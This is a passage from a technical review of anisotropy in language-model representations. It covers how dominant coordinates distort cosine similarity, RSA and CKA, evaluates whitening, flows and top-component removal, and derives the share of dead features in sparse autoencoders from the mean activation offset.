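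- Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers have exceptionally high variance.
- Also removing the top seven principal components left poor agreement in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.
- Replacing cosine with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the two vectors' coordinates, helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

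Standardising works on one coordinate at a time, so it can't remove a dominant direction spread across many coordinates. A spike token also inflates $\sigma_i$. For example, a single value of 2,500 among 1,000 tokens gives a coordinate a standard deviation of about 79, and dividing by 79 nearly erases that coordinate for the other 999 tokens.

### Contextuality reconsidered

These results change how to interpret Ethayarajh's finding that, in some late layers, the vectors for two uses of a word are no more alike than those for two random words. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurements without the five coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity. The average cosine similarity between random words then did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model, and two uses of the same word were consistently more alike than random words.

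The late layers therefore still encode word identity, which a few coordinates had obscured in cosine similarity. Ethayarajh's random-word baseline corrects for inflated average similarity, but not for differences in similarity that a few coordinates control. Earlier claims that late layers lose word meaning have the same problem. Once the coordinates were standardised, late layers agreed with human ratings about as well as middle layers did. But position and neighbouring punctuation are part of a word's context, so removing the coordinates that respond to them may also remove some real effects of context.

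### Comparing whole representations

Researchers also compare entire sets of vectors, such as those from two layers, two models, or a model and a brain. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) does this through pairs of inputs. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses it to compare language models with brain recordings. For every pair of inputs, the paper computes one minus the Pearson correlation between their vectors, separately for the model and the brain, then rank-correlates the two lists of results.

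Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average across coordinates. It doesn't subtract the mean vector of the cloud, so a mean offset remains. If $\mathbf{x}=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{y}=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{z}'$, and the offset is much longer than the deviations, then

$$1-\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) \approx \frac{\|\mathbf{z}_\perp-\mathbf{z}'_\perp\|^2}{2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}$$

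where $\perp$ marks the part at right angles to $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. A large offset therefore makes cosine rank pairs by the distance between their deviations instead of the angle. The deviations (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. After centring, the first pair has the higher cosine. With a large offset, the second pair does, because it is closer together. The final rank correlation in RSA can't undo this change of order.

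*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) popularised for neural networks, avoids this problem. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the vectors for the same $N$ inputs. The matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ hold the dot products between every two inputs, and multiplying by $H=I-\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ on both sides centres them. Linear CKA is the cosine between the centred matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

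$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\;HLH\rangle}{\|HKH\|\,\|HLH\|}$$

Centring removes the mean offset exactly, but large variances still matter. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write CKA in terms of principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle\mathbf{u}_i^X,\mathbf{u}_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

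Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the vector of all inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. As PC1's share of the variance approaches 100% in both clouds, CKA approaches $\langle\mathbf{u}_1^X,\mathbf{u}_1^Y\rangle^2$, which depends only on the two PC1s. Some language models come close to this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and finds that, in models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

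A single long vector can largely determine CKA. Two unrelated clouds of 1,000 inputs in 50 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, have a CKA of about 0.05. If the same input has a vector of length 1,000 in both clouds, CKA rises to about 0.998. Two language models that both produce a very long vector for the first token could therefore look almost identical even if their other tokens were represented in unrelated ways. If two clouds are identical except that one input has a vector that long in only one of them, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.01. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Davari, Horoi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of collapse in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) by moving a single input, which did not affect how well the classes could be separated.

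Nguyen and colleagues found a natural case in image networks, where long stretches of layers had high CKA with one another because a few images, often with the same background colour, produced very large activations. The pattern disappeared in all three training runs they examined when they left out the most dominant 10% of images, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

The table compares the methods. In it, "large coordinate" means a coordinate with a large variance, since a constant coordinate is part of the mean offset.

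| Measure | Mean offset | One large coordinate | One very long vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Raises all values | Dominates | Affects only its own pairs |
| Euclidean distance | No effect | Dominates | Affects only its own pairs |
| Rank correlation of coordinates | Raises all values | Small effect | Affects only its own pairs |
| RSA with Pearson correlation | Can reorder pairs | Dominates | Affects $2/N$ of pairs |
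| Linear CKA | No effect | Dominates | Dominates |

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that unequal scaling of coordinates affects both RSA and linear CKA, and proves that two networks computing the same function can have a CKA close to zero.

Measures that use only the order of distances are more robust to long vectors. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, count how often the question "Is A closer to B than to C?" has the same answer in both clouds. Unrelated clouds score about 0.5. When they moved 2% of the 1,000 points in one copy of a cloud far away, CKA fell almost to zero. Their score fell only to about 0.94, the lowest value possible in this test, because 94% of triplets contain none of the moved points. A large coordinate can still distort measures based on order, because it changes the distances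 between all points.

### When the scale of a coordinate is arbitrary

In some models, training leaves the size of a coordinate undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. Suppose a user has the vector (2, 3) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' first coordinate by 10 and dividing the user's by 10 leaves both predictions unchanged, but the items become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine between them rises to 0.98.

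In general, if $A$ and $B$ hold the model's parameters and $D$ is any invertible diagonal matrix, then

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = AB^\top$$

One common training objective is $\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2$, where $X$ is the table of users and items. It depends only on the product $AB^\top$, so every choice of $D$ gives the same loss. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

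The result does not apply to a second common objective, which penalises the user and item vectors separately. This fixes their scale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues analyse only linear models, though they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

Multiplying an RMSNorm gain $g_j$ by 10 and dividing every weight that multiplies coordinate $j$ by 10 leaves a transformer's output unchanged, but makes that coordinate ten times larger in the normalised vector. Cosines between normalised vectors therefore depend partly on an arbitrary scale set during training. Coordinates of the residual stream can't be rescaled independently in this way, because enlarging one changes the root mean square and so rescales all the others in the normalised vector.

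*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training with dot products and then comparing with cosine. If a model scales its vectors to length 1 during training, as many sentence-embedding models do, changing $D$ would usually break that constraint. Scaling them afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary choice has already affected their directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks some exceptions, though they are unlikely in a large and varied set of vectors. For example, multiplying the first and second squared coordinates of the four vectors $(\pm1,\pm1)/\sqrt{2}$ by 1.5 and 0.5 keeps their lengths at 1 but changes some of their cosines from 0 to 0.5.

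### Cosine against rank-based measures

In the largest direct comparison, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. It scored each measure by the rank correlation between its values and human labels, and grouped the models by the share of total variance in their largest coordinate.

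The best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in the ten models where that share was below 1%, and by 0.055 in the nine where it was above 1%. Rank correlation between the two vectors' coordinates gained 0.053 by itself, so the advantage doesn't come from picking the best of many measures. One coordinate can contribute at most about $3/d$ of a rank correlation, or 0.4% with 768 coordinates. Measures that sum absolute differences also did well, because they don't square large values. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

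| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in largest coordinate | Gain over cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 15% | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA | 0.91 | 10% | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 8% | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.42 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.05 | 0.4% | −0.001 |

The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain better than average cosine did, with a linear correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.69. An inflated average cosine does little harm if no single coordinate dominates the differences between vectors. For example, random pairs in the embedding model E5-large have an average cosine of 0.70, higher than in Qwen2.5-7B, but cosine still works well for E5-large, whose largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance.

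Parupudi also removed each model's top ten principal components. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top components slightly lowered cosine's score, so those directions held useful information.

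Even with the gain of 0.055, the nine models score far below the 0.602 that the other ten reach with cosine, so changing the measure doesn't make a plain language model a good embedding model. The comparison leaves out standardised cosine, which often did better than rank correlation in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests.

### Checks to run

1. Average the cosine over random pairs and split the average by coordinate. With 768 coordinates, an even share would be 0.13% each.
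2. Measure how much of the variance lies in the largest coordinate and along PC1. A coordinate with more than 1% deserves attention, though that threshold comes from only 19 models.
3. Remove the largest one, three and ten coordinates and report $r^2$ with the original cosines. Remove the same numbers of random coordinates as a control.
4. Leave out spike tokens before averaging the tokens of a text. A spike of 2,500 becomes 50 in the average of a 50-token text and 25 in that of a 100-token text, so the averaged vectors would differ by length.
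5. Repeat the analysis with standardised vectors and with rank correlation. If the conclusion changes, it depended on a few coordinates.
6. For RSA and CKA, repeat the comparison without the leading principal components, as *Language, Not Code Abstraction* does, and without the inputs that have the longest vectors.
7. Shuffle the inputs in one cloud to find the score that unrelated representations would get. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated round clouds have a linear CKA of about 0.80 unless the calculation corrects for sample size.
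8. Before dismissing a coordinate as noise, replace it with its mean inside the model and measure how much the predictions change.

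## Making representations isotropic, and whether it helps

Researchers make representations more isotropic either by transforming a trained model's vectors or by changing how a model is trained. Transforming the vectors often brings cosine similarity closer to human judgements of similarity in meaning, but it can make the vectors worse for classification. Some models improve slightly when training makes their representations less isotropic.

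### Removing the top components

The *all-but-the-top* method of Mu and Viswanath has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ from every vector.
2. Find the principal components $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \dots$ of the centred vectors.
3. Subtract each centred vector's projection onto the top $D$ components:

$$\mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\big)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

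(The printed algorithm projects $\mathbf{x}$ instead of $\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}$. This subtracts part of the mean twice and leaves a constant offset.)

They suggest a $D$ of about $d/100$. Dimension reduction normally discards the weakest directions, and this method discards the strongest, because in word vectors those mostly track word frequency. On seven sets of word pairs, agreement with human ratings rose by an average of about 1 point for word2vec and 2.4 points for GloVe, although GloVe lost 2.6 points on one set. (Here and below, a point is 0.01 of rank correlation.)

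Rajaee and Pilehvar's cluster-based method instead works within each cluster and centres each one on the origin. This also removes the distances between cluster centres, which loses information if the clusters differ in meaning.

### Whitening

Whitening keeps every direction but gives them all the same variance. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, apply it to sentence vectors. With vectors written as rows, they look for a matrix $W$ such that

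$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\,W$$

has the identity as its covariance matrix. The covariance of $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is $W^\top C\,W$. If $C = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds their variances, one solution is

$$W = U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

This transformation rotates the vectors onto their principal components and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Keeping only the first $k$ columns of $W$ reduces the vectors to $k$ dimensions, which saves memory and speeds up search.

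Take four vectors, A = (14, 12), B = (12, 14), C = (8, 6) and D = (6, 8). Their mean is (10, 10), so the centred vectors are (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (−4, −2). The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 8\\ 8 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

Its principal components are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with variance 18, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with variance 2. The centred A has coordinates $\sqrt{18}$ and $\sqrt{2}$ along them, so dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1). Likewise, B, C and D become (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The table compares the resulting cosines with those from centring alone and from all-but-the-top with $D=1$.

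| Pair | Original | Centred | Whitened | Top component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.988 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| A and C | 0.998 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.976 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A is closest to B after centring, closest to C after removing the top component, and equally close to both after whitening. The best method depends on what the two directions represent. If the wide direction separates sport from politics and the narrow one reflects writing style, centring gives the best comparison. If the wide direction reflects sentence length and the narrow one reflects meaning, removing the top component does. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between the methods.

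Su and colleagues argue that the cosine formula assumes a standard orthogonal basis, and that an anisotropic cloud suggests the embeddings are not expressed in one. This part of their justification is weak, because a cloud can also be long in one direction when the texts really differ most in that respect.

### Learned flows

Whitening can stretch and rotate a cloud but can't straighten a curved one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, use a *normalizing flow*, an invertible neural network, to turn BERT's sentence vectors into a round Gaussian cloud. BERT itself doesn't change. If $f^{-1}$ maps a sentence vector $\mathbf{u}$ to a point in the Gaussian cloud, whose density is $p_Z$, training maximizes the average of

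$$\log p_Z\big(f^{-1}(\mathbf{u})\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(\mathbf{u})}{\partial\mathbf{u}}\right|$$

The first term rewards moving vectors to where the Gaussian is dense, near the origin. The second penalizes shrinking the space, so the flow can't move every vector to the origin. Each main step stays invertible by splitting a vector into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and changing only $\mathbf{b}$, to $\mathbf{b}+g(\mathbf{a})$. Subtracting $g(\mathbf{a})$ reverses the step for any function $g$.

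The best linear flow is whitening, up to a rotation that doesn't affect cosines. If $f$ can only shift the vectors and multiply them by a matrix, the objective becomes the likelihood of a Gaussian, which is highest when the Gaussian's mean and covariance match the data's.

### Penalties during training

CosReg penalizes the average cosine similarity between vectors, which depends only on the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It therefore doesn't directly affect how evenly the vectors spread around that mean, which explains why Rudman and Eickhoff found almost no isotropy in models trained with it.

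Their own method, I-STAR, acts on the spectrum, the list of variances along the principal components. It adds $\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star)$ to the training loss, with $\text{IsoScore}^\star$ computed from the token vectors of all layers together. Researchers can use a positive $\lambda$ to make the representations more isotropic or a negative $\lambda$ to make them less so.

### Contrastive training

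Most models that produce sentence vectors for search learn from pairs. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of two related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. For a related pair $\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}$ and $M$ randomly chosen "negatives" $\mathbf{x}^-_i$, all of length 1, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}/\tau}}{e^{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\mathbf{x}^-_i\cdot\mathbf{y}/\tau}}$$

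where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest negatives count. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, prove that as $M$ grows, the average loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}^-}\big[e^{\mathbf{x}^-\cdot\mathbf{x}/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

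The first term is lowest when related texts have identical vectors (*alignment*), and the second is lowest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere (*uniformity*). A uniform distribution on the sphere has a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, so it is also isotropic.

The exponential makes this a stricter condition than CosReg's. If half the vectors are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), their average dot product is 0, the same as for vectors spread evenly around the unit circle. But with $\tau=1$, the average of $e^{\mathbf{x}^-\cdot\mathbf{x}}$ is 1.54 for the two points and 1.27 for the circle, because the exponential penalizes close pairs more than it rewards distant ones.

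### The argument for isotropy

The work on flows and whitening relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Transformer representations are anisotropic.
2. Anisotropy hides information about meaning.
3. Making the vectors isotropic reveals that information without losing anything useful.
4. When scores rise after such a change, isotropy is the reason.
5. Representations should therefore be isotropic.

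Most models satisfy the first claim on at least one measure, but the other claims need separate evidence.

### Does anisotropy hide meaning?

The best evidence that making representations isotropic helps comes from seven datasets of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The table shows the rank correlation between those ratings and cosine similarity, averaged over the datasets and multiplied by 100. SBERT is a version of BERT trained further on labelled sentence pairs to compare sentences. "Shortened" means whitening that keeps 256 dimensions in the base models and 384 in the large ones.

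| Model | Unchanged | Flow | Whitening | Whitening, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| BERT-large | 62.6 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| SBERT-base | 75.0 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| SBERT-large | 76.6 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 78.5 |

The flow figures come from Li and colleagues and the rest from Su and colleagues. Both flows and whitening are invertible when they keep all the dimensions, so they can't add information about meaning. BERT's vectors must already have contained that information in a form that cosine similarity didn't capture. The flow also made cosine similarity less dependent on wording. Its correlation with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, went from −0.50 to −0.28, close to the −0.25 for human ratings.

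*TSDAE* (2021) reports that a reimplementation of the flow reproduced the published results. But the gains depend partly on fitting the transformation to the test sentences, without using their ratings. When the researchers fitted it to other text, BERT-base's average gain fell from 5.9 to 1.7 points for the flow and from 5.5 to 3.9 for whitening.

Other changes can help just as much. Li and colleagues compared several on one of the seven datasets, the STS benchmark:

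| BERT-base vectors | Correlation × 100 |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 47.3 |
| Last layer, top component removed | 51.8 |
| Last layer, standardised | 55.5 |
| First and last layers averaged | 59.0 |
| Last layer, top 10 components removed | 60.4 |
| Last layer, standardised, top 6 removed | 63.5 |
| Last layer, flow | 65.6 |

Averaging two layers, with no attempt to make the vectors isotropic, gained 11.7 points. (The paper describes these as the last two layers, but Su and colleagues found that its code uses the first and last.)

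The benefit also depends on how the vectors are compared. The review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) reports that later researchers found the flow did worse than plain averaging when they used Euclidean distance. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif tested transformations on text clustering and found that anisotropy had only a limited effect. These results fit a narrower version of the claim, that anisotropy obscures meaning when vectors are compared by cosine similarity, but not necessarily when other methods are used.

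### What the transformations lose

Whitening amplifies weak directions, including those that contain mostly noise. This probably explains why shortened whitening beat full whitening in all four models. Both versions give every remaining direction equal variance, so isotropy can't explain the difference. Full whitening also lowered the correlation on the SICK-R dataset by 1 to 5 points in every model.

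The losses are larger in classification. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) trained linear classifiers on vectors from eight models, using seven datasets. The table shows average accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Dimensions | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| SBERT | 768 | 81.7% | 77.6% |
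| OpenAI embeddings | 1,536 | 84.5% | 77.3% |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.5% | 66.2% |

Accuracy fell after whitening in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. The paper's text reports a drop in all 56, but one score in its results rose by 0.14 points. Whitening did increase isotropy as intended, raising the IsoScore of LLaMA2's vectors from near 0 to almost 1.

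In theory, whitening shouldn't affect a linear classifier. A classifier that computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ on the original vectors has an exact counterpart on the whitened ones, with weights $W^{-1}\mathbf{w}$ and an adjusted constant. In the example with four vectors, the rule $x_1+x_2>20$ separates A and B from C and D. After whitening, the rule $6\tilde{x}_1>0$ does the same. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so an invertible linear map can greatly improve it without making new classifications possible.

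Suppose two equal-sized classes lie 10 apart along one of 768 directions, and each class has a variance of 1 in every direction. Two vectors from the same class have an average squared distance of 1,536, and the gap adds 100, or 6.5%, for vectors from different classes. The total variance along the gap is 26, so whitening divides the squared gap by 26, and the gap then adds only 0.25%. The classes are still just as separable, but clustering and nearest-neighbour methods have far more trouble finding the gap. A linear classifier trained on limited data can also overfit more easily, because the noisy directions now have as much variance as the useful one.

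Small samples make this much worse. If a sample has no more vectors than dimensions, whitening generally places every pair of vectors at exactly the same distance, which erases all information about which texts are alike. The CR dataset has 3,777 product reviews, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions, and whitening lowered LLaMA's accuracy on this two-way classification task from 90.4% to 60.8%. AnglE-LLaMA still scored 72.3%, so the erasure can't have been complete in every case. But sample size probably explains much of why the losses grow with the number of dimensions, a pattern Forooghi and colleagues observed without giving a cause. BERT's smaller losses are better evidence about the effect of whitening itself.

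Mu and Viswanath trained neural classifiers on word vectors and found that removing the top components improved accuracy in 34 of 40 comparisons, by an average of 2.85%. Those components mostly tracked word frequency, so deleting them lost little useful information. But their method, all-but-the-top, isn't invertible, so if a deleted component did contain something useful, no classifier can recover it.

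### Is isotropy what helps?

I-STAR provides a more direct test, because it changes isotropy during training, when the model can adapt. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks. With a negative $\lambda$, which makes the representations less isotropic, I-STAR scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, lower in five and the same in one.

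The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. I-STAR also had two extra settings to tune for each task, which gave it an advantage over the baseline. The results across values of $\lambda$ are more informative. More isotropy generally went with lower scores, most clearly on question answering, textual entailment and sentence similarity. These results are good evidence against increasing isotropy during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that less isotropy is better. Rudman and Eickhoff note that the results could be different for pre-training.

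One possible reason is that useful representations need fewer dimensions than the space has. Raising isotropy with I-STAR also raised the intrinsic dimension of the sentence vectors, and lowering isotropy reduced it. Bernas and colleagues similarly suggest that anisotropy may reflect an implicit reduction in dimension that helps large models generalise.

Contrastive training spreads vectors out and produces good embeddings, but it also changes which texts end up near each other, so its success isn't clear evidence that isotropy helps. Wang and Isola separated the two effects by starting from an image model that they had trained with a poor temperature. When they continued training for uniformity alone, the vectors spread out more evenly but classification got worse. Training for alignment alone also made it worse, and accuracy improved only when they trained for both.

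Alignment and uniformity don't capture everything that contrastive training does for text. On the image dataset ImageNet-100, the best model trained directly for these two properties reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for the best one trained with the contrastive loss. On sentences, the contrastive loss did better, reaching 77.5% on film reviews and 83.9% on product reviews, compared with 73.8% and 81.0% for direct training.

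### Current embedding models

More recent results suggest that the transformations mainly help models not trained to compare texts. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved sentence similarity for BERT and LLaMA but not for OpenAI's embeddings or several fine-tuned models. In the table of similarity scores above, full whitening raised BERT-base's score by 5.5 points but SBERT-large's by almost nothing.

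Parupudi's comparison of 19 models, the newest from 2024, shows the same split. Removing the top ten components helped cosine similarity in the nine models with a dominant coordinate but slightly hurt it in the other ten. In those nine, removing just the first component gave more than two-fifths of the improvement.

Removing ten components from the nine models closed only about a third of the gap between their average score and that of the ten unmodified models. This estimate is rough because the two groups contain different models, but most of the advantage of good embedding models seems to come from something other than the lack of a few dominant directions.

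Contrastive training doesn't guarantee that representations spread evenly across dimensions. E5-Mistral, an embedding model trained this way, still has a dominant coordinate, while multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model, has none.

Tests with trained classifiers are further evidence that contrastive training changes the content of representations. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* modified Llama models so that each token could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. This change alone made random words more similar in every layer, and small neural networks trained on the vectors often did worse at predicting properties of words. When the researchers added contrastive training, the networks became consistently better at predicting whether a verb describes a lasting action or one with an endpoint. A trained network can compensate for an offset or a stretched direction, so a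 more even spread is unlikely to explain the improvement. But contrastive training brought no consistent gain over the original models in predicting how concrete a word is.

Whitening is still used where cosine similarity has to work without further training. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), for example, whitens and shortens text embeddings to help select examples for training language models. Here, the results on sentence similarity suggest fitting the transformation on many more texts than there are dimensions, dropping the weakest directions, and checking the result against labelled pairs. A higher isotropy score can't replace that check, because whitening raises the score even when it makes the vectors less useful.

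## Activation offsets and dead features in sparse autoencoders

A large mean offset can stop most features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from ever activating. Researchers call such features *dead*. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on several models and found almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3. They trace the difference to the mean activation vector, and subtracting that vector first eliminates most of the dead features.

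### Encoder, decoder and activation rules

With the encoder's intermediate step written out as $\mathbf{p}$, the equations of an SAE with $n$ features are

$$\mathbf{p} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{p}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, written $\mathbf{w}_i$, is the direction that feature $i$ responds to, and $p_i$ is the feature's *pre-activation*. The function $f$ usually follows one of three rules:

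| Rule | Value of $z_i$ | Penalty added to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $p_i$ if positive, otherwise 0 | $\lambda$ times the sum of the $z_i$ |
| TopK | $p_i$ if positive and among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | None |
| JumpReLU | $p_i$ if above a learned threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | $\lambda$ times the number of non-zero $z_i$ |

The sparsity penalty in ReLU autoencoders shrinks every active feature towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) recommends TopK partly because it avoids this shrinkage. JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary between tokens.

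A feature that is zero on every input adds nothing to any reconstruction, so its weights receive no gradient and it tends to stay dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no steps to prevent this.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

Many features are dead before training begins. In an untrained SAE, the biases are zero and each $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a random direction of length 1. Simon and colleagues split the pre-activation into two terms:

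$$p_i = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on the content. Suppose one coordinate is always 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two features with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on the large coordinate have shifts of 10 and −10. Their signals have a standard deviation of about 1, so the first feature activates on every input and the second never activates.

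The ratio $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, introduced earlier, compares the typical size of the mean offset with that of the signal.

### The share of dead features

The share of features that start out dead follows from $\gamma$ in a few steps. (Here $C$ is a number, not the covariance matrix.)

1. The dot product of a random unit vector with $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is roughly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\sqrt{d}$. This is the distribution of shifts across features.
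2. If the variance is spread over many directions, each feature's signal has a standard deviation of about $\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs.
3. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $u$. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is 4.26.
4. A ReLU feature is dead if its shift is below $-C\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{d}$, because even the largest signal can't make its pre-activation positive.

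Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

$$P(\text{dead, ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of coordinates $d$ cancels out, so the formula applies equally to AlphaFold3's 384 coordinates and to a model with 4,096.

With TopK, a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is high, shifts differ between features far more than signals do, so nearly the same $k$ features win every time. To join them, a feature has to reach the shift that only a fraction $k/n$ of features exceed. That shift is $t\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $t = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. Replacing zero with this higher bar gives

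$$P(\text{dead, TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, one feature in 128 can be active at a time, and $t$ is 2.42. At $\gamma=3$, $C/\gamma$ is 1.42, so the formulas give a dead fraction of $\Phi(-1.42)\approx 8\%$ for ReLU and $\Phi(1.00)\approx 84\%$ for TopK. At $\gamma=15$, the fractions are $\Phi(-0.28)\approx 39\%$ and $\Phi(2.14)\approx 98\%$. The TopK figures include the features that are dead under ReLU, since TopK never selects a negative pre-activation.

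The TopK formula is only approximate at low $\gamma$ because its threshold leaves out the signal. On any one input, the pre-activations of different features have a standard deviation of $\|\mathbf{x}\|/\sqrt{d}$, and $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ is about $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2+\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|^2$. The true threshold is therefore higher than the shifts alone would make it. Using this higher threshold in the same derivation gives $\Phi\big(t\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^2}-C/\gamma\big)$.

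| $\gamma$ | ReLU | TopK | TopK with the higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 87% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The higher threshold has a large effect at $\gamma=1$ and very little from $\gamma=3$ upwards. This agrees with Simon and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, where their TopK formula became accurate above $\gamma=3$.

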